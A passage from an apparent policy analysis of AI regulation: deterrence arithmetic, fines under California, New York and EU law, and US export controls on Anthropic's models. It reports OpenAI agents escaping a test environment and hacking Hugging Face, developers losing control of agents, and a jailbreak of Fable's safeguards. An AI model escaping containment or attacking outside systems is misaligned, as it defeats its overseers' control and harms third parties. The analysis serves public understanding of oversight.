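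High scores may also reflect things companies would have done without a pledge. All 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments described what their models can do, which companies normally do to market their products. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten signatories. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

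A company can also score well through disclosure that does little for safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which a company appears safe by meeting formal measures with little practical value. An index that awards a point just for having a document is especially vulnerable to this, because a company can write the document without changing how it tests or releases a model.

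The Seoul record allows a better test of whether a pledge changed anything. Of the nine companies in the 2026 safety index, five signed and have frameworks, Mistral and Z.ai signed and have none, and DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor have one. Signing therefore didn't guarantee a framework. The five that have one might have written it anyway, and Anthropic's predates the summit by eight months. There is stronger evidence that the pledge affected timing, because Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 all published within the same ten days in early February 2025. They had little reason to do so except the deadline they had accepted, so the pledge probably determined at least when they published.

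Later improvements are harder to credit to a pledge. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. To separate the effects of a pledge from those of the deadlines, a researcher would need dated records of each company's practices before and after it signed, and comparable records from similar companies that did not sign. Internal records of costly decisions would be the most convincing evidence. If a company's documents from the time gave the pledge as the reason for delaying a profitable release, the pledge was more than marketing.

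Auditors hired under the September 2026 accord may soon see records of this kind, but outside researchers will still have to score the companies using public documents unless the companies choose to publish the audits.

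## Working out whether a penalty would deter

The pledges of 2023 and 2026 carry no penalty, and the fine for violating Biden's reporting requirement could not exceed $10,000. California, New York and the European Union have enacted far larger penalties. A developer may still ignore a rule with a large maximum fine if it expects to escape punishment, or if complying would cost more than the fine.

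### The deterrence condition

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analyzed lawbreaking as a comparison of costs, and the same comparison works for a company deciding whether to follow a rule. A company that weighs only costs complies when:

cost of complying < (chance of penalty × size of penalty) + other losses

- The cost of complying covers staff time, testing and any sales lost while a product waits. It leaves out anything the company would have spent without the rule.
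- The chance of penalty is the chance that officials discover the breach, bring a case and win it.
- The size of the penalty is what the company would actually pay, which may be well below the legal maximum.
- Other losses are the further costs the company expects from breaking the rule, such as departing customers, canceled contracts and private lawsuits.

The chance of a penalty is often lower than it first seems, because several things must happen before a company is penalized. If officials have a 50% chance of discovering a breach, a 20% chance of bringing a case once they know, and a 60% chance of winning, the company has a 6% chance of paying a penalty, which is the product of the three.

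The condition leaves out other influences on compliance. Many companies obey the law without doing this calculation, because their directors have legal duties or their lawyers will not approve a deliberate violation. Others misjudge the odds. The manager who decides to skip a test may earn a bonus for an early release and pay none of the fine. The condition also ignores harm to the public, so it can help predict whether a company will follow a rule, but it can't be used to judge whether the rule is worth having.

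### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer earns $50 billion a year, and a rule requires it to finish a safety test before release. The test delays a product that brings in 5% of revenue by seven days. If the developer never recovers those sales, the delay costs:

$50 billion × 5% × 7/365 ≈ $48 million

Before counting other losses, a maximum fine of $1 million cannot deter this company at any probability, because even if it were certain to pay, it would still save about $47 million. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the company once the chance of a penalty passes about 3.2% (the $48 million saving divided by $1.5 billion).

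With the 6% chance calculated above, the expected fine is $90 million and the company waits for the test. If officials become half as likely to bring a case, the chance falls to 3%, the expected fine falls to $45 million, and the company releases early, even though the maximum fine hasn't changed. The company would also release early if the regulator usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, because a $150 million fine deters it only if the chance of being fined is above 32%.

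A fine deters more easily when complying is cheap. If publishing a required document costs $300,000, a $1 million fine deters once the chance of being fined passes 30%. The same fine can be useless against a company that would have to delay a product to comply.

The $48 million is also uncertain. It would be too high if most customers bought a week later, and too low if they signed long contracts with a rival. The calculation uses revenue, but a company deciding whether to wait would care about the profit it would lose.

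### The maximum penalties in three laws

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can enforce it | Enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General; Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | August 2, 2026 |

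Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which groups the three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, on September 29, 2025. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (California Legislature, 2025).

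California Business and Professions Code *§ 22757.15* (2026) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under this section, though they have some duties under SB 53.

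For the company in the worked example, the fines would exceed the cost of the delay only after 48 violations. The penalty section doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts 48 days counts as one violation or 48, and how a court counts the violations could matter more than the $1 million figure.

Under SB 53, a company still writes its own safety framework, but breaking it is now unlawful. The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework in releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and it found no sign that OpenAI had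 put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

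OpenAI may have read its own document correctly. But a duty to keep promises does little to restrain a developer if it can decide what an unclear promise means on the day it releases a product. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public report shows that it has sought a penalty over the release.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute defines losing control of a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack is not known to have hurt anyone. A fine for failing to report, however large, could not have influenced OpenAI in this case because the law did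 not require a report.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Stricter rules would bind OpenAI's competitors too, so the request may have been partly commercial.

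### The lawsuit under older California laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

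Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims yet. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI told the Associated Press the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

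*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation. At that rate, the company in the worked example would need more than 19,000 violations before the total exceeded the cost of its delay. Small penalties can add up to large totals because California courts can count a misleading statement separately for each person it reaches. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

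Bonta is also asking the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky. Either remedy could cost OpenAI more than a fine under SB 53. An order to give up profits is especially well suited to deterrence because the amount rises with what the company gained by breaking the law. But that amount would be hard to prove, since a court would have to work out how much OpenAI earned from testing models one way rather than another.

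The suit also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas from Bonta's office with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This bears on the chance of a penalty because, if the allegation is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power had trouble learning what happened in an incident that was already public.

### New York's RAISE Act

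New York's law has a similar design. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing risks, file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026. The duties begin on January 1, 2027, so no company can have broken them yet.

The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. At those maximums, the company in the worked example would have owed more than its $48 million saving after three violations, compared with 17 under the final version. The amendments also replaced a test based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

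Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The final version gives the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write rules and enforce the law. That power may matter more than the lower fines, because detailed rules can make a breach easier to prove, which raises the chance of a penalty. New York has not yet shown how many staff it will assign to the work.

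### The EU AI Act

The European rules apply to American developers that offer their models in the EU. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, its AI Office held technical discussions with providers.

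If the Commission finds that a company with $50 billion in turnover broke the rules intentionally or negligently, it can fine the company up to $1.5 billion, the figure in the worked example. It can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information, supplying misleading information or withholding access to a model for an evaluation, according to the EU AI Act's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer that refuses the Commission can owe a fine even if its model turns out to be harmless. American federal evaluators cannot impose such fines.

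The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out. If the company in the worked example earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing that market entirely would cost it more than $800 million a month. Within two months, the loss would exceed the largest possible fine.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked for information. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. A European association of small technology companies complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face hack with "silence". The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels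 for complaints and whistleblowers.

A more serious test followed in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said, without naming companies, that the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

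Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission's best answer is probably that an exemption for research was never meant to cover a break-in at another company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that providers had to report the OpenAI incident under the act but may not have to report future ones. If the exemption does apply, the 3% fine is irrelevant to such tests, just as SB 53's fine was irrelevant to the July hack. As of early December, no public report shows a fine against any provider under these rules.

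### Federal attempts to override state law

A developer estimating its chance of paying a state penalty also has to consider whether the state law will survive. Republican leaders tried to include a moratorium on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed in December.

Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). He had the Justice Department set up a task force to bring the cases and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*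 (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge it.

Despite the order, SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. The Justice Department could argue that such laws burden commerce between states, because a developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas. In 2023, the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win by upholding a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the costs fell on farmers in other states. A challenge to SB 53's publication requirements might do better by arguing that they compel companies to speak.

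By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law overriding the state statutes. In November California was still working out how to apply SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) offered the state detailed advice on questions such as how specific a framework should be. For now, the federal campaign has mainly given companies a reason to hope that the duties will disappear, which gives them less reason to spend money on compliance early.

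### A penalty that officials did not use

A stated fine may do little by itself, as American rules on clinical trials show. Since 2007, federal law has required the sponsors of many trials of drugs and medical devices to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors that fail to do so. The maximum fine was originally $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor had not complied within 30 days of a formal notice. Inflation adjustments have since raised both amounts.

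A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year beyond the 30 days could therefore owe about $3.65 million at the original rate, far more than it costs to post results. By the deterrence condition, almost all sponsors should comply, but a 2020 study in *The Lancet* by Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, sponsors had reported 41% on time and 64% at any point.

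The main explanation is the low chance of being penalized. The FDA sent its first formal notice, to the drug company Acceleron, in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress created the fine. It sent only a handful more over the next few years, and it is not known to have fined anyone between 2007 and 2024. The daily fine starts only after a notice, so a sponsor that had not received one could be years late and owe at most the initial $10,000 for the delay.

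Officials could easily find violations, because anyone can look up a trial on the website and see that the deadline has passed and the results are missing. They lacked the staff or the will to pursue these cases. AI regulators would often have a harder job, because they would have to discover a breach inside a company's private systems before deciding whether to pursue it.

The record also suggests that an unused fine isn't worthless. Nearly two-thirds of the trials eventually reported results, and companies did better than universities and hospitals even though the FDA was fining neither. Drug companies have compliance departments and need the FDA's goodwill for their next product. Frontier AI developers also have lawyers, but they don't need a federal license to release a model.

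SB 53 has no compliance figure like the one for clinical trials. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that the information will be anonymized and aggregated. Readers will learn how many incidents developers reported, but not which companies reported none or whether those companies had any to report.

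### The case against high fines

The most obvious remedy for a weak penalty is to raise it, but a higher penalty can discourage companies from reporting breaches they discover themselves. Suppose, again for illustration, that a breach carries a $100 million fine and hiding it carries another $100 million. A company that reports the breach pays $100 million, while one that hides it pays $200 million if caught and nothing otherwise. Hiding the breach therefore costs less on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%.

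The events since July give this objection some support. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack publicly and to the European AI Office, and within four months it faced a European inquiry, a subpoena and a lawsuit. Another developer might conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet, although it could hardly have done so after Hugging Face had noticed the attack.

Lawmakers can reduce the temptation to hide a breach without lowering the maximum fine for everyone. If prompt reporting cut the fine in the example to $20 million, hiding the breach would pay only when the chance of discovery was below 10%. Aviation regulators already do something similar, generally waiving penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days. Protecting whistleblowers also reduces the temptation, because it makes discovery more likely. According to the law firm Steptoe, SB 53 lets employees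 sue if a company retaliates against them, so a manager who wants to conceal an incident has to worry that anyone who knows about it might report it.

A fine that a large company would barely notice could bankrupt a start-up, and the fear of it might keep new developers out of the market. California and New York largely avoid this problem with their $500 million revenue threshold. Basing fines on a percentage of turnover also adjusts them to a company's size, but the European formula does so only for larger providers. Below €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is a fixed €15 million, which would equal 30% of a year's sales for a provider with €50 million in turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small provider is unlikely to face the maximum for a minor breach. Lawmakers who wanted more certainty could drop the fixed amount.

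Vague duties are a harder problem. When a company can't tell what a rule requires, a huge fine may lead it to cancel useful work or overwhelm officials with paperwork. Under a law such as SB 53, weakening its promises is easier, because the company writes the promises that the state enforces. A higher fine for breaking a framework gives the company's lawyers a stronger reason to replace "will" with "may consider", wording that Stelling and colleagues had already found in many frameworks. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a single unclear condition in a document OpenAI had written.

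The best reply is to define the duty precisely before setting a large fine. New York's Department of Financial Services can use its rulemaking power to specify what a framework has to contain, and a legislature could set minimum requirements that a company's own framework cannot weaken. Scaling the fine to the severity of the breach, as California does, also protects a company that honestly misread an unclear rule.

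A higher maximum may lower the chance that anyone pays it. A company facing a $1.5 billion fine will spend heavily on its defense, and officials with few lawyers may settle or choose an easier target. In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Companies may calculate more carefully than people who commit ordinary crimes, so the finding may not apply to them. But in the worked example, a $1.5 billion fine no longer deterred the company once the chance that officials bring a case was halved. A legislature can cause that drop without changing the fine, by cutting the enforcement agency's budget.

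## Using pressure other than a stated penalty

Federal officials cannot fine a developer for declining a voluntary test, but they can pressure it in other ways. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, and the company withdrew its two newest models the same evening. Supporters of voluntary oversight argue that developers will usually cooperate without such pressure.

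### The case for voluntary cooperation

Supporters of voluntary agreements argue that AI changes quickly and that officials can revise a testing agreement in weeks, while a federal statute needs votes in both houses of Congress. New York's legislators, for example, replaced their law's test based on computing power before the law took effect. But a legislature can set the duty and the penalty in a statute and leave the technical details to an agency, as New York did with its Department of Financial Services. Pledges can also become outdated, and the testing promises of 2023 still don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

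Testers also need help from the developer's staff, who know how they trained the model, can switch off its safeguards and can often explain a strange result. Needing this help doesn't mean the company should be free to refuse it. Bank examiners depend on a bank's records and employees, and the bank can't turn the examiners away.

The third premise is that trust leads people to share information that compulsion would miss, because officials cannot demand a report on a problem they have never heard of. The best evidence comes from aviation, where pilots and others have sent well over a million confidential reports since 1976 to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. But pilots report partly because the Federal Aviation Administration is lenient with those who come forward, and a regulator without penalties has no leniency to offer.

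Finally, companies may keep their promises because they fear that Congress will otherwise pass a law that is worse for them. But each company pays for its own tests, while all of them benefit if Congress does not act, so a developer can skip an expensive test and hope that its rivals' good conduct will prevent legislation. This is riskier for the largest developers, since a single failure at one of them could prompt Congress to act.

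Together, the premises support close cooperation within a legal duty more than they support a right to refuse. The best remaining argument for voluntary testing is that it can start sooner. The testing center signed its first agreements about nine months after it was created, while Congress has not yet passed a general law. Until it does, other pressures have to keep reluctant companies cooperating.

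### Government purchasing

An agency can make testing a condition of a contract. A vendor that refuses loses the sale, and one that knowingly lies about complying can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. An agency can therefore use its purchasing to make a public promise enforceable without a new AI law.

Purchasing pressure works directly only on companies that want the government's business, and it loses its force when a company doesn't need the contract or the agency can't do without the product. Its effect can spread to other sales, however. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which applies only to companies selling to the state but may shape what other customers expect.

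Officials can also use purchasing for purposes unrelated to testing. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When talks failed, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, labeled the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures.

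Anthropic sued on March 9 (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), and the court called the government's written justification "slim". The court did not accept that a customer's normal freedom to walk away from terms it dislikes extended to punishing the seller. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

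### Reputation, peers and the chemical industry

A company that stays out of a scheme its rivals have joined may have to explain why to customers, investors and recruits. It may also have to do so in court, because voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become what Ropes & Gray calls "de facto standards of care", meaning the level of caution that judges and juries expect of a reasonable company.

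This pressure is strongest on developers with a well-known brand or a planned share sale. It did little to get DeepSeek or Alibaba to produce safety frameworks. It also works only if outsiders can see who is cooperating, which the secrecy of the June framework prevents. It weakens when the leading companies retreat together, as four did from their pledges to pause.

The chemical industry provides a long test of peer pressure without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a program that required all members to adopt codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Members assessed themselves. The association could in principle expel a company but did not use that threat to enforce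 the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

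King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work. Their comparison has weaknesses. Plants estimate their own emissions, so members might have looked worse because they measured more carefully. Non-members may have copied good practices from members, which would hide some of the program's benefit. Companies also chose whether to join, so the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

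Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger accounted for companies' choice of whether to join in a 2013 study with data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. But their companion study, also from 2013, found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while gradual pollution mostly harms other people. If AI developers behave similarly, peer pressure should do more to stop thefts of model weights than to reduce risks that fall on the public.

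In 2005, the trade association began requiring certification by outside auditors. The September 2026 accord includes outside auditors from the start, but like the early chemical program, it sets no penalty for a poor result. King and Lenox's study also relied on emissions data that federal law required plants to report. No comparable public database covers AI developers, so nobody could repeat the study on them today.

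### The threat of legislation

A credible threat of regulation can change how companies behave before any law passes. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found in a 2000 study that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, where companies had more reason to expect strict laws. The threat applies to every company the law would cover, including those with neither government contracts nor a public brand.

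Incidents tend to revive the threat of AI legislation. Within days of the news that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). But a company that has watched Congress discuss AI for more than three years without passing a general law may reasonably doubt that the next bill will pass. Trump's campaign against state AI laws also weakens the threat of legislation from the states.

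Some developers may not fear legislation. A company that asks for stricter rules, as OpenAI did in California, has little reason to keep a voluntary promise just to prevent a law.

### Consumer-protection law

The FTC can treat a false public promise as deception if it would mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offense. It first gets an order, often by settlement, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. State attorneys general can often seek penalties without first getting an order, as California's attorney general is doing in his suit against OpenAI.

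This law can apply to a company that never signed a federal pledge if the company made specific claims to the public. A court can check a statement such as "We tested this model for biological risks before release." A developer can protect itself by announcing a policy change before acting on it, or by saying less to begin with, so strict enforcement might make companies more honest but less informative.

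### The export controls of June 2026

Governments can also apply an existing power to a new problem. Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, who received it for defensive security work.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already tense. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over who could use an earlier version of Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly urging emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

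Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

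The main events followed within three weeks:

- June 12, about 1 p.m. Eastern time: officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
- June 12, 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It requires a license before any foreign national can use either model, in any country. By about 10 p.m. the company has cut off all users.
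- June 14: Anthropic's technical staff arrive in Washington for talks, which reach an impasse two days later.
- June 26: the government lets Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.
- June 30: Lutnick withdraws the controls, and Fable returns to the public the next day.

Lutnick's letter did not mention American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, and the restriction also covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

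The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Fortune (2026) reported that account and Sacks's denial of any link to the Pentagon dispute. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

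A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also disputed the danger, saying that the technique exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

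Outsiders don't have enough evidence to know what was said on the calls. The company's technical claim was specific enough for other experts to test, but the letter gave no details of the jailbreak. Officials may have had reasons other than the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the limits to fears that China could obtain or copy the model, and those fears would have remained even if the jailbreak was trivial.

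Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing. The staff and computing power could help an underfunded tester, but they also make it more dependent on a company it examines. According to DW, which relied on a Reuters report, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively.

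### Whether export law covered the models

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without a draft rule or public comments. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

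Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter relied on. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, regulates military-intelligence uses and applies to a defined set of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries, including allies. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

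Both provisions help the government only if letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. Model weights probably qualify as technology, but Fable's users never received them and only sent prompts and got replies. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

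The government had two main replies. The first was that foreign developers can train their own models on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation, so access may eventually transfer some of the technology. The second was that some answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they explain how to build a cyberweapon. This argument would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

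Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". According to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter might not restrict chatbot access at all. Bullock and Phillips-Robins seem closer to being right about ordinary users, although the government had a better case for controlling the model weights.

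Anthropic had strong reasons to obey the letter even if its legality was doubtful. The letter warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and a willful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review procedures, so a challenger must generally show that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated, while one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, before any known ruling on whether they were lawful.

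### What "voluntary" means when the state has other powers

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any licensing requirement. The letter did not directly contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only section 3 and Lutnick relied on a different law. A company's lawyer could therefore have read the order correctly and still missed the risk.

The order nevertheless seems to have shaped what officials expected. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had told Anthropic that Fable's release was the first test case for the order. The agencies had not yet designed the voluntary framework, so Anthropic had no finished terms to follow. Its cooperation with the government did not protect it. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that it had given officials the release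 date several times without hearing an objection.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the controls as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could reach other developers. Later events partly support that description. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and were deciding which organizations could use new models. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private releases. But Lutnick had written in June that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

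The licensing label goes a little too far, because a normal licensing system has an application, criteria and a duty to decide. OpenAI could legally have declined the request, but it made its choice knowing what had happened to Anthropic. Whether a scheme is voluntary therefore depends both on its text and on the other powers that the same officials hold over a company that refuses.

### Predictable penalties and discretionary pressure

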